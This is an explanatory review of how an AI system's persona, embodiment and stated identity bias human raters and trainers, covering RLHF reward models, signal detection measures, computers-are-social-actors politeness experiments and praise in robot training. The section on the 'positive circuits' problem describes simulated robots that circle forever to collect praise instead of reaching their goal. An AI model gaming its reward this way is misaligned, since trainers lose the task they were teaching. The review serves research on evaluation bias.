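# How an AI system's embodiment, persona and presentation alter the judgments of its human evaluators

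## What does it mean for presentation to alter a judgment of an AI system?

People who judge an AI system's work also encounter the system's presentation, which might be a text box, a voice, a cartoon face or a robot. Their judgments can change with the presentation even when the work stays the same. Suppose a shopping assistant tells customers that a 20% discount followed by a second 20% discount comes to 40% off, when the correct figure is 36%. One group of people reads the answer in a plain text box and gives it an average of 4 out of 10. Another group reads the same answer beside a picture of a smiling character called Maya and gives it an average of 6. If people were assigned to the groups at random, the two extra points came from adding Maya, because both groups read the same wrong answer.

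Since the 1990s, researchers in psychology, robotics and computing have studied how a system's presentation alters people's judgments of it. Here, an evaluator is a person whose rating, reward, comparison, approval or correction helps to judge or train an AI system. Presentation is everything about how an output reaches that person apart from its substance. It includes the system's embodiment (its physical or on-screen body, including its face and its presence in the room) and its persona (the character it displays through its name, manner, warmth and claims about itself). It also includes voice, tone, format and stated identity, which is what evaluators are told the system is, such as "human", "AI" or "expert".

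Presentation can alter many kinds of judgment. Users submit ratings to companies, annotators pick the better of two answers, and people teaching a robot reward or punish what it has just done. A manager approves or refuses an action that a software agent proposes, a doctor follows or sets aside an automated diagnosis, and an operator decides whether to switch a system off.

### How comparisons become training

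Some of these judgments shape the system's later behaviour, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard loop. A pretrained model produces outputs, and people say which of two they prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Training then adjusts the pretrained model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

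The usual reward model gives each output a score r and predicts that people prefer output A to output B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The formula uses only the difference between the scores, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons can reveal only this difference. Suppose a good answer scores 1 higher than a faulty one, so evaluators choose it 73% of the time. If the faulty answer has a friendly tone that adds 1 to its score, evaluators will choose each answer half the time, and a reward model trained on many such choices will learn to score the tone as highly as correctness. A cartoon face beside both answers would add the same amount to each score and leave the difference unchanged, though it could still raise ratings out of ten.

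The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists comparisons, rankings, numerical ratings, annotations against rules and written critiques as forms of human feedback. It warns that people who label answers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### Leniency, sensitivity and the kind of feedback

Maya's two extra points have more than one possible explanation. The evaluators may have been lenient, noticing the mistake but accepting work at a lower standard than they would otherwise apply. Or they may have lost sensitivity, because the character distracted them and made them worse at telling good answers from bad ones. A separate effect would be a change in the kind of feedback, where evaluators see the mistake and hold to their standard but offer encouragement instead of a correction.

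Signal detection theory, a framework for judgments on noisy evidence, separates an evaluator's leniency from their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell good answers from faulty ones. In a simple model, each answer leaves the evaluator with an impression of its quality. These impressions follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered on 0 for faulty answers and on 1 for good ones. The evaluator passes any answer whose impression is above a pass mark. The table compares a neutral evaluator with a lenient one, who has lowered the mark, and with a less sensitive one, to whom good answers have come to look more like faulty ones.

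| Evaluator | Average impression (faulty, good) | Pass mark | Good answers passed | Faulty answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Lenient | 0 and 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Less sensitive | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% |

If good and faulty answers are equally common, the less sensitive evaluator passes half of all answers, just as the neutral evaluator does. An experiment that compared only average pass rates would therefore miss the effect of presentation. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The lenient evaluator is right 67% of the time, compared with 69% for the neutral evaluator, and this small drop gives little indication of the extra faulty answers the lenient evaluator passes.

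Two statistics measure these effects separately, and *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives the formulas. Let H be the share of good answers passed (hits), F the share of faulty answers passed (false alarms), and z the function that turns a percentage into a distance in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well an evaluator tells good work from bad. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], locates the pass mark relative to the midpoint. The neutral and lenient evaluators both have a d′ of 1, but c is 0 for the neutral evaluator and −0.5 for the lenient one. The less sensitive evaluator has a d′ of 0.5 and a c of 0. The experimental literature also uses an effect size d, without the prime, to measure how far a change in presentation moved people. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard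 deviation.

The percentage of correct verdicts cannot replace these statistics. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people who score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test. Both have a d′ of 2, and the lower scorer just says yes more readily.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same analysis for people who supervise AI. The supervisor's task is to detect errors, so a hit is an error caught, and a lenient supervisor reports few errors whether or not they exist. For reliance, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, and includes only cases where the person's initial decision differed from the advice.

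Presentation can also make a judge stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit an assistant's restaurant recommendations. They kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed, but varied the accompanying account of how the assistant had checked its work, from no account to a long one with claims of verification. They also varied whether each piece of evidence was labelled with its restaurant's name. Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the account grew longer, the most susceptible model's rate of wrongly rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two frontier models barely changed. The longer account thus raised that model's standard for accepting a recommendation, while its detection of errors stayed nearly constant. The study did not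 test human judges, and the evidence that exposed each error was always visible, so the result is weak evidence about errors that are hard to find.

A shift in c is not enough to identify its cause. Suppose Maya makes every answer, good or faulty, look half a point better, and the evaluator's pass mark stays at 0.5. Then 84% of good answers and 50% of faulty ones pass, the same rates as for the lenient evaluator. Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed this more generally in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using simulated observers of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow tails make a line look longer or shorter. They simulated the illusion by changing how long the lines looked, which altered c but not d′. An evaluator who thinks the work is better therefore produces the same record as one who thinks it is poor but passes it. To tell them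 apart, a researcher needs more evidence, such as a private opinion alongside the public rating.

Signal detection reduces every verdict to pass or fail, so it doesn't capture the kind of feedback an evaluator gives. "Six out of ten, well done" and "six out of ten, the second discount applies to the reduced price" carry the same score, but a developer can learn what to fix only from the second. Even an evaluator who judges a machine's performance accurately changes the feedback a learning system receives by praising its effort or withholding a punishment to avoid discouraging it.

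### Why presentation might have these effects

The best-known explanation is the hypothesis that "computers are social actors", which Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed in the 1990s. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, a review of their experiments, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". On this view, a voice or a conversational turn triggers habits that people learned with one another, such as politeness, even if they don't believe that the machine has feelings. Later tests of the hypothesis have had mixed results.

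Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, say the original idea has too few testable propositions, and they try to supply some. They class a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape as primary cues, each enough by itself to evoke a social response. They class wording, size and a machine-like voice as secondary cues, which have weaker and less consistent effects. If the ranking is right, Maya's picture should matter more than her choice of words. But the ranking predates the spread of fluent chatbots, whose wording may have a stronger effect than that of older machines.

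Such cues are supposed to produce social presence, the sense of being with someone rather than using a tool. This sense could contribute to more than one of the effects above. An evaluator who feels observed may soften a harsh mark, and one who is focused on a face has less attention left for the arithmetic.

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, intentions or feelings to something that is not human, varies a good deal between people and occasions. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) traces the variation to three factors: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit the object, the wish to explain and predict what the object will do, and the desire for company. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* explains that eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger the first. The theory therefore predicts that evaluators will differ in how much they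 anthropomorphise the same machine, with lonely people doing so more. Because the wish to explain also plays a part, evaluators may interpret a machine that fails in baffling ways in more human terms than one that works as expected.

People do not always attribute more human qualities to a robot that is presented as more human. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, showed 99 students a video of either a small humanoid robot or a taller, less human-looking one. They told some students that the robot acted by itself and others that a person in another room controlled it. Students applied human-like behavioural traits more readily to the less human-looking robot, and human social qualities more readily to the remote-controlled one. The researchers had expected the humanoid, autonomous robot to attract the most human attributions. They suggest that the humanoid,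 under two feet tall, looked like a toy, and that students were describing the hidden operator. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

Two further mechanisms do not require evaluators to treat the machine as a person. The first is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait spreads to others, so that an evaluator who finds Maya likeable also finds the answer clearer and more accurate. This would make every answer look better in the data. The second is that appearance sets expectations, and their effect on judgment is harder to predict. A polished body may suggest competence and lead evaluators to give the system the benefit of the doubt, or it may lead them to judge a failure against a higher standard. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, report that people often react with discomfort or rejection when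 a system's human-like appearance exceeds its abilities.

### Human-likeness in the machine and in the eye of the observer

Much of the literature uses "anthropomorphic" both for robots that look human and for people's habit of treating them as human. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, separate the two. Human-likeness is the degree to which a design includes elements that mimic human features or behaviour, while anthropomorphism is an inference that the observer makes. They often occur together, as when a robot with a face and a moving gaze leads people to credit it with intentions. But people also attribute moods to plain office software, and a robot with carefully designed eyes can fail to prompt such inferences.

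Researchers who change a machine's appearance need a separate measure of what participants attribute to it. If they add a face and ratings stay the same, perhaps evaluators resist being swayed by human-like machines, or perhaps the face never made this one seem human to them. But Phillips and de Visser note that the anthropomorphism scale in the Godspeed questionnaire, an instrument for rating robots, mixes questions about appearance with questions about attribution. What people attribute to a machine can also depend on which human features it has. In work that Phillips and de Visser cite, faces led people to credit robots with feelings and moral judgment, while arms, legs and hands suggested an ability to act on the physical world.

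For language models, Xiao and colleagues sort the cues into perceptual (an avatar), linguistic ("I", "maybe", "please"), behavioural (taking the initiative) and cognitive (apparent reflection or self-correction). They define anthropomorphism as an exchange in which designers embed cues and users respond to them, which combines what Phillips and de Visser separate. The combined definition suits designers, but the separation is more useful for working out why a rating changed, because it lets researchers ask at which step the change occurred.

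### When presentation is evidence

Presentation is sometimes part of what is being judged, so an evaluator who takes it into account is not always making a mistake. Patience is part of what a tutoring program offers, and a customer-service bot that insults customers does its job badly even if it gives them the correct refunds. Warmth is relevant when evaluators are asked which system they would rather deal with, but not when they are asked whether a discount was 36% or 40%.

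The way a system presents an answer can also be evidence of how good the answer is. Locke and Robinson show that the best criterion, or pass mark, depends on how common each kind of case is and on how bad each mistake is. With the numbers from the table, and with both mistakes equally bad, the best mark for a system whose answers are 62% good is 0, the lenient evaluator's mark. It yields 71% correct verdicts, while a mark of 0.5 yields 69%. If the system hedges some answers with "I think" and 62% of those are faulty, the best mark for the hedged answers is 1, so an evaluator who judges them more strictly is using the evidence well.

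Hedges are useful to an evaluator only if they track the model's errors. Xiao and colleagues class hedges among the surface markers that can imply a state of mind the model does not have, and an evaluator learns nothing from a model that writes "I think" at random. Maya's smile is also uninformative, since a designer can attach it to any model. A stated identity is sometimes useful, because it is sensible to rely more on an answer from a model with a strong record. But when evaluators are supposed to be establishing that record, letting the name influence their marks counts the reputation twice. Presentation biases a judgment when it changes the verdict on a quality that it is not part of and does not predict.

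### Holding performance constant

To measure such a bias, researchers must change the presentation without changing the work. This is fairly simple for written output, because they can show the same text under different names, labels or pictures and randomly assign people to versions. Tone is harder to isolate, because a warmer answer needs different words, and researchers must check that both versions still include and omit the same facts. Some studies change only what people are told about the system. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants an identical interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. This design tests whether people are responding to an imagined human behind the screen, a rival explanation to the social-actors hypothesis.

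Live conversation adds a further difficulty because people may ask a friendly character different questions, and its answers will then differ in quality as well as in style. Researchers often deal with this through the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person operates the machine while participants believe that it acts alone. The operator can follow the same script with a robot, an on-screen figure and a bare voice, and can make the same mistake at the same moment in each. Errors need to be scripted because real failures rarely happen when a study needs them. However, the operator usually knows which version is running and may be slightly quicker or more forgiving with one of them. Recordings remove that risk, but participants cannot interact with the system.

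Robots' bodies are hard to match, so two robots seldom differ in human-likeness alone. In the study by Crowell and colleagues, both robots had the same voice and script and closely matched movements. The researchers stood the small robot on a table to bring its head level with the tall one's, but they still suspected that its size had affected the answers.

Many experiments also show evaluators only faulty answers. If evaluators pass more of these answers under one presentation than another, they may be more lenient or less able to tell good answers from faulty ones. Researchers can separate the two only by having evaluators judge both good and faulty answers from each version of the system.

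## Are people polite to a machine that asks them to rate it?

People tend to soften their opinion of someone's work when that person asks for it. Psychologists treat this as a form of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that seem polite or approved of instead of saying what one thinks. Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrated it with their own book about how people respond to media. If either of them phoned to ask how you liked it, you would probably say it was fine, but you might give a stranger a less flattering answer. They reported that people also do this when a computer asks about its own work.

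Researchers test this claim by changing only where people give their ratings. If ratings rise when the machine itself asks, people's opinion of the work has probably not changed, so the difference is a fairly direct measure of leniency.

### The original experiment

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, recruited 30 Stanford undergraduates who already used computers for email and word processing. Chiasson (2004), in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, describes the procedure, which had four steps:

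1. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each one, the student indicated how much they already knew about it. Students believed that the computer was choosing facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order.
2. The students took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions.
3. The computer told every student that the same 8 answers were correct, and displayed praise for its own tutoring. The praise made it obvious which opinion would be the polite one.
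4. The students rated how well a list of adjectives, such as "competent", "fair" and "friendly", described the session. Ten of them did so on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in the next room and ten on paper.

The researchers kept the program's humanlike features to a minimum. It used no pictures or sound, and it called itself "this computer", never "I".

Students who answered on the computer that had taught them gave higher ratings than the other two groups. Their ratings were also more alike, which the researchers had predicted because polite answers vary less than honest ones. A second experiment, with another 30 people using computers that spoke, produced the same pattern. Effects across the two experiments ranged from d = 1.07 to d = 2.06, which is very large for social psychology. When questioned afterwards, all the students denied being polite or considering the computer's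 feelings. Nass and his colleagues took this to mean that the politeness was unconscious, but students would also have said this if the computer had not affected their answers.

Groups of ten are too small to measure such an effect well. A difference has to reach about d = 0.94 to be statistically significant, so an experiment of this size reliably detects only very large effects. If the true effect were a medium 0.5, fewer than one in five such experiments would detect it, and those that did would overstate it. An estimate of 1.07 from 20 people is compatible with a true effect anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 2.0. The second experiment makes a pure fluke less likely, but it was just as small.

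### Handheld computers, virtual characters, websites and phones

Later researchers tested the idea on other machines, and several again used paper as the comparison. Chiasson gave 33 university students and 39 children aged 10 to 12 a tutorial about animals, then had them answer questions either on the same computer or on paper. The adults rated the computer an average of 3.86 out of 5 on screen and 3.68 on paper, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The children's averages were 4.49 and 4.03, a gap of about one standard deviation. But the children were no more positive on screen about the tutorial, the scoring or their own experience. Paper is also an awkward comparison because it changes the medium as well as the recipient of the answers, and a child may simply be in a better mood while using a computer.

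*Media Equation Revisited* (Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) tested this with MAX, a life-sized virtual man. After talking with him for ten minutes, 63 people gave their opinions either to MAX himself, on paper while facing him, or on paper in another room. People rated his competence higher when he asked than when they filled in the form in front of him (d = 0.66), but ratings of his friendliness, naturalness and liveliness did not differ significantly. No rating differed significantly between MAX's own interview and the form in the other room, where people should have felt freest to criticise him. With four scales and two comparisons on each, chance alone could produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

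In an early test, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*) had 25 people carry out seven tasks on a handheld computer or smartphone. Contrary to what politeness would predict, participants reported fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present than when it was absent. Their performance on the tasks explained their attitudes much better than the presence of the device did.

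Comparisons between two devices are cleaner because people answer on a screen either way. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) varied both the computer and the website on which 72 people gave their ratings. Changing the computer had no significant effect, but changing the website did (d = 0.49), though the plausible range was 0.02 to 0.96. Perhaps people had come to think they were dealing with the website rather than the computer.

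Carolus and colleagues (2018) then tested 108 people with smartphones. Ratings were practically identical whether people gave them on the phone they had just used or on another unfamiliar one (d = 0.015), but lower when people answered on their own phone (d = 0.57). The researchers had predicted this drop, reasoning that people feel closer to their own phone and answer it more honestly. But politeness toward the phone being rated doesn't easily explain why ratings fell only on people's own phones. People holding their own phone may just have been reminded of a device they preferred.

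Researchers have also tested whether human touches in a survey make people present themselves in a better light. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001), in *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, gave 3,047 people an online questionnaire about drinking, drug use, voting and similar topics. Some saw a photograph of a male or female researcher with a personal greeting, and others saw only the study's logo. The program also addressed half of them by name and repeated some of their earlier answers. Neither change affected how many embarrassing admissions people made or how they scored on two standard scales of socially desirable answering. On one of these scales, people scored 8.91 out of 20 with the personal version and 8.84 with the impersonal one. The photographs did affect attitudes to gender, which were slightly more feminist among people who saw the woman.

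Two more large studies by the same researchers, one of them by telephone, did not change the overall result much. People did not rate the machine in any of this work, so it does not test the politeness effect itself. But it does suggest that a face and a first name are not enough to make people using a computer feel that they are in someone's company. Tourangeau and colleagues suggested that the laboratory results differed because students who know they are in an experiment look for clues to its purpose, whereas people filling in a survey at home think it is a survey.

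### Rating a robot to its face

People would be expected to be more polite to a robot than to a computer. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested this with 107 students at the university of the German armed forces in Munich. Each student sat 88 centimetres from Pepper, a humanoid robot, for a short chat. A hidden operator selected Pepper's lines from a script. The robot asked about pets and favourite colours, gestured with its arms, and said it found the laboratory walls bare and planned to paint them glitter-pink.

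Afterwards 36 students gave their ratings to Pepper, 36 gave them to NAO, a different humanoid robot, and 35 gave them to a tablet. To keep the comparison fair, all three devices displayed the questions and read them out in a computer voice, the students answered aloud, and the robots kept still. Pepper left the room before NAO or the tablet began asking the questions.

| Ratings given to | Likability of Pepper (out of 5) | Quality of the conversation (out of 5) |
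|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 3.05 | 4.16 |
| NAO | 2.78 | 4.13 |
| Tablet | 3.09 | 4.36 |

None of the differences from Pepper's own interview was significant. The likability gap between Pepper and NAO was in the direction that politeness predicts (d = 0.41, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.88). But the tablet, which should have led to the frankest answers, produced slightly higher ratings than Pepper on both measures. Students reported a stronger sense of social presence with Pepper than with the tablet, so the robot had some of the intended effect on them, but that effect did not appear in the ratings.

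Leichtmann and Nitsch had several doubts about their experiment. The chat lasted only a minute and a half and contained nothing to criticise, so high marks for the conversation may have been sincere. The students were mostly young men with a military background, and one item on the likability scale asked whether they would like the robot as a co-worker. A future officer might say no even if he liked the robot. Pepper also asked about "robot 1" instead of asking "How much do you like me?". The sample was also too small. The researchers had planned for a medium to large effect, which would need 84 people, but an effect of typical size for social psychology would have needed 222.

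FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this experiment as the only replication of the 1999 paper and marks it as failed. The list is incomplete, and "failed" oversimplifies a result that does not rule out a likability effect of 0.88.

### The same experiment, thirty years later

All of these studies changed the machine, the task or both. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) reused the original published scripts, with the same 20 facts, fake scoring and self-praise, and again kept pictures, voices and the word "I" out of the program. Her 132 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, rated the computer either on the machine they had used or on an identical one in the next room. She left out the paper group because it involved a change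 of medium.

Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7 (d = −0.03). In the original study, the average was 5.6 when people gave their ratings on the same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one. The ratings also varied about as much in one group as in the other. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and 0.3, which rules out an effect close to the original one but not a small amount of politeness.

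The ratings on the other computer were higher than in the original study, which complicates the idea that people have stopped being polite. If politeness had added a point to the original ratings and then disappeared, the ratings on the same computer should have fallen towards 4.5 instead. One possible reason, which Heyselaar mentions, is that people now assume computers share data and so were polite on both machines. The 4.5 may also have been an unusually low average from ten people, or Dutch students in 2022 may have liked the tutorial more than that group of Stanford students had.

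### An overestimate, a novelty or the wrong test?

The simplest explanation is that the original experiments greatly overestimated the effect. Every later test that compared two similar devices (phones, robots or desktop computers) produced an estimate well below 1.07, and most were close to zero. The remaining significant results are scattered across one scale for MAX, one set of questions for the children in Chiasson's study, a website and people's own phones. Either a small true effect or no effect combined with journals' preference for positive findings would produce this pattern.

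Heyselaar argues instead that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new, as a computer that taught and praised was in the early 1990s. She cites children who at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching but lost that advantage within three weeks. Novelty alone can't explain the 1999 result, however, because all the students had used the same machine, and excitement about it should have raised the ratings in every group. For her explanation to work, novelty would also have to make the computer seem like someone whose feelings mattered.

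The other experiments don't fit this idea well either. None of Goldstein's participants had used a handheld computer before, and only 5 of the 107 students who met Pepper had taken part in a robot experiment, yet neither group was polite. Novelty may have contributed to the original result, but that part of the theory is hard to test because nobody can now recruit students who have never used a computer that talks to them.

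The third possibility is that the effect is real but people need stronger signs that they are dealing with someone than these experiments provided. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer they believed was human than they did a computer interviewer, which suggests that a more human-like machine might have more influence. Pepper's failure to earn better ratings than a tablet is evidence against this, although 90 seconds of small talk gives people little time to form a relationship.

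Alternatively, people may be lenient only when they see flaws, and a conversation rated above 4 out of 5 leaves little room for leniency. Leichtmann and Nitsch suggest adding small errors or making the conversation more controversial. This would be an especially useful test, because leniency would do harm when the work is bad. But a lack of flaws can't by itself explain why the original effect is missing. Heyselaar's participants gave the computer middling marks and still weren't more lenient when the computer itself asked for the rating.

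The difference between general politeness and tact matters to anyone who uses the ratings. Suppose a good answer deserves 8 out of 10 and a faulty one deserves 4. An evaluator who adds a point to both out of general politeness leaves them four points apart. An evaluator who raises only the faulty answer, to 6, out of tact halves the difference, and a developer reading the scores will underestimate the fault.

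### Chatbots that ask how they did

A modern chatbot seems a much better test of the idea than a 1990s text tutorial. Nass later listed features he expected to trigger politeness, including language use, sustained interaction, attention to the user and a role that humans usually fill, such as teacher. A chatbot has all of these. Many chat services also collect ratings inside the conversation, which matches the same-computer group in the 1999 experiment.

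Yet no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had a language-model chatbot ask some people to rate it while others rated the same conversation elsewhere. Recent work relies on the older theory or argues by analogy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents, calls the social-actors idea "a useful theoretical anchor" for discussing politeness. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026), researchers cite Heyselaar's result but expect the effect to hold for chatbots, because chatbots are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but their reasons for it assume that novelty and social cues explain the earlier results, which is disputed.

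There are also reasons to expect less politeness. People give language models more direct commands and use fewer polite phrases than they did with earlier chatbots. *One size fits all?* (2026), which tried to transfer a test of everyday considerateness from people to robots, reports that participants treated robots less considerately than they treat humans, even after the researchers had adapted the situations to suit robots. Collecting ratings on a separate page or device is a simple precaution while the question is open, but the existing evidence does not justify subtracting a politeness bonus from chatbots' existing ratings.

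## Does a robot's appearance change the praise and correction people give while teaching it?

People who teach a robot judge it while it acts, not after it has finished its work as in the politeness experiments. They usually press one key for a good move and another for a bad one, and the robot changes its behaviour in response to these signals, which researchers call evaluative feedback. If a charming robot gets more praise than a plain one for the same moves, it may learn the task worse, because it will treat some of its mistakes as successes.

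### Trainers praise more than they punish

People tend to give more praise than correction even to learners that have no face or voice. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, gathered evidence of this from earlier experiments. In one, Thomaz and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to cook. Sixteen of them gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of the session, when the robot usually performed worst. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) put the positive share of all feedback in that experiment at about 70%.

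Knox and Stone also added up the feedback from 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs cleared fewer than ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment.

People may praise a bad performance to encourage the learner rather than out of leniency. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that people judge an action against the learner's previous behaviour, and describes several sensible ways to teach like this, such as praising a flawed action because it improves on earlier ones, then punishing the same action once the learner has mastered it. On the first day, a trainer might praise a robot learning to fetch a cup for turning towards the kitchen, then reprimand it a week later for doing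 only that. A count of positive key presses therefore mixes leniency with encouragement, and experimenters need to know what the trainer was trying to achieve to separate the two.

### How praise can stop a robot from finishing

The 46 trainers used TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method Knox and Stone developed. Each key press counts as +1 or −1. People take a moment to react, so the program spreads the credit over the actions it took just before the press. It learns from these examples to predict how much reward the trainer would give for any action in any situation, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The predictor serves much the same purpose as the reward model in RLHF, but it learns from praise and punishment for single actions rather than from comparisons.

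TAMER uses only the reward for the next action. Most reinforcement learning programs plan further ahead, and a surplus of praise can make them fail badly. Such a program adds up predicted future rewards, after multiplying each one by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

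Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step, the task ends when the robot reaches its goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. A three-step path to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Walking in circles for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the robot maximises its reward by never reaching the goal. The trainer could give a larger reward for the final step, but it would have to exceed 10 to make the path the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to exceed 100. If the program doesn't discount, any circuit that brings slightly more praise than punishment on each lap has infinite value, so no reward at the goal is large enough.

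Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem, and they tested it in two ways. They first gave a program that planned ahead the reward predictors that 19 people had trained on the car task. With no discounting, all 19 led to the worst possible result, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. The cars collected more predicted praise as they got worse at reaching the top of the hill. The researchers watched five of the undiscounted cars, and each was repeating a loop.

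Those people had trained a program that valued only immediate reward, so they might have taught a planning program differently. In the second test, 42 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a small maze, and the researchers randomly assigned them to discount factors between 0 and 1. The robots reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose, and the difference between the two extremes was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). After training, 35 of the 42 reward predictors contained at least one loop with more praise than punishment.

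The trainers adapted to some extent. All trainers whose robot used a discount factor of 0 gave more praise than punishment, but most of those whose robot used 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

A robot with a discount factor of 0 avoids the trap because it never adds up the rewards from a loop. It compares only the moves open to it now, and it heads for the goal as long as the trainer praises the move toward the goal a little more than the others. Equal generosity to every move cancels out, just as a cartoon face beside both answers cancels out in a comparison, but extra praise given only to mistakes does not. Generosity can also stop such a robot from exploring, because a mediocre move that has earned some praise has a higher predicted reward than an untried move, whose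 predicted reward is zero.

The main drawback of valuing only immediate reward is that the trainer has to guide every step. A robot that plans ahead could learn where the goal is and find another route if someone blocked the first. Knox and Stone kept this advantage in simple tasks by sending the robot straight back to the start when it reached the goal, so that the task continued. In the example above, the three-step path then also earns +1 at every step indefinitely, so it ties with the circle at 10. If the trainer gives 2 for the final step, the path is worth about 13 and the robot chooses it. In their experiment, robots with a discount factor of 0.99 learned well in this version of the maze. However, the general surplus of praise caused problems again when the program couldn't update its plans evenly across the whole maze, as would happen in more complex tasks.

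The effect of a robot's appearance on its learning could therefore depend on how it changes people's feedback and how the robot uses that feedback. If a sweet face leads people to add the same small amount to their feedback for every move, a robot that considers only immediate reward will mostly be unharmed, while one that plans ahead may start going in circles. If the face mainly leads people to withhold punishment for mistakes, both kinds of robot will learn less.

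### Plus and minus points for a robot dog

Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2006), in *Use of Praise and Punishment in Human-Robot Collaborative Teams*, tested whether people reward and punish partners differently depending on how the partners look. Twelve students played a game in which they and a partner named or counted objects in pictures. The researchers told them they were playing over a network with five partners in turn: a human, a computer, a very human-like robot called PKD, a more mechanical humanoid called Tron-X, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The students saw a photograph of each robot, but not of the human or the computer. Every partner got 20% of the answers wrong in one round and 40% in another.

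After each answer, the screen showed whether the partner was right. Students could then give as many plus points as they chose for a correct answer, or minus points for a wrong one. Because the software marked the answers, any difference in points would have to come from how students chose to respond to the result, not from a cute partner distracting them from its mistakes.

The differences between partners were not statistically significant. The closest to significance were in how many plus points students gave at a time (p = .096) and how often they gave minus points (p = .090). The abstract nevertheless reports as a finding that people praised the most human-like and animal-like robots more and punished them less.

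This claim comes from comparing the partners two at a time. For example, students punished AIBO less often than the human (p = .039) and the computer (p = .020), but only in the round with fewer errors. Five partners make ten pairs, so comparing every pair on all four measures at both error rates would take 80 tests. Chance alone would produce about four results below .05 in 80 tests, and the researchers reported four. None is close to .005, the usual threshold after correcting for ten comparisons.

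Students' estimates of how many errors each partner had made did not vary significantly with the partner (p = .461). Some said they found AIBO "very cute" and did not want to punish it. If there was an effect, it looks more like leniency than a failure to notice mistakes. But the partners were shown as photographs, and only one student was convinced that he had played with a real robot.

The researchers expected the differences to grow with more participants. Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008), in *The carrot and the stick*, repeated the game with 25 students, who each played with AIBO and with a human partner. Twelve students were in the same room as their partner. They sat back to back with AIBO and could hear its motors as it moved. The other 13 saw only a picture of AIBO and had a human partner in another room.

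Students praised AIBO more often than the human partner for correct answers (p = .014), but did not give it more points each time. They punished the two equally often and equally hard, so the earlier sign that people punish AIBO less did not reappear. Having the partner in the room made no significant difference. However, with groups of 12 and 13, only a difference of about d = 0.83 or more would have been significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

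The extra praise may have little to do with AIBO's body. The researchers had told the students that the task was easy for people but much harder for a robot, so the students had reason to praise the robot more warmly for succeeding. Bartneck and colleagues suggest that students expected little of AIBO and were pleasantly surprised. Students were also more satisfied with its performance than with the human's, although both made the same share of errors. The second experiment had no computer or other robot as a partner, so it cannot show whether a dog-shaped machine gets more praise than a plain one.

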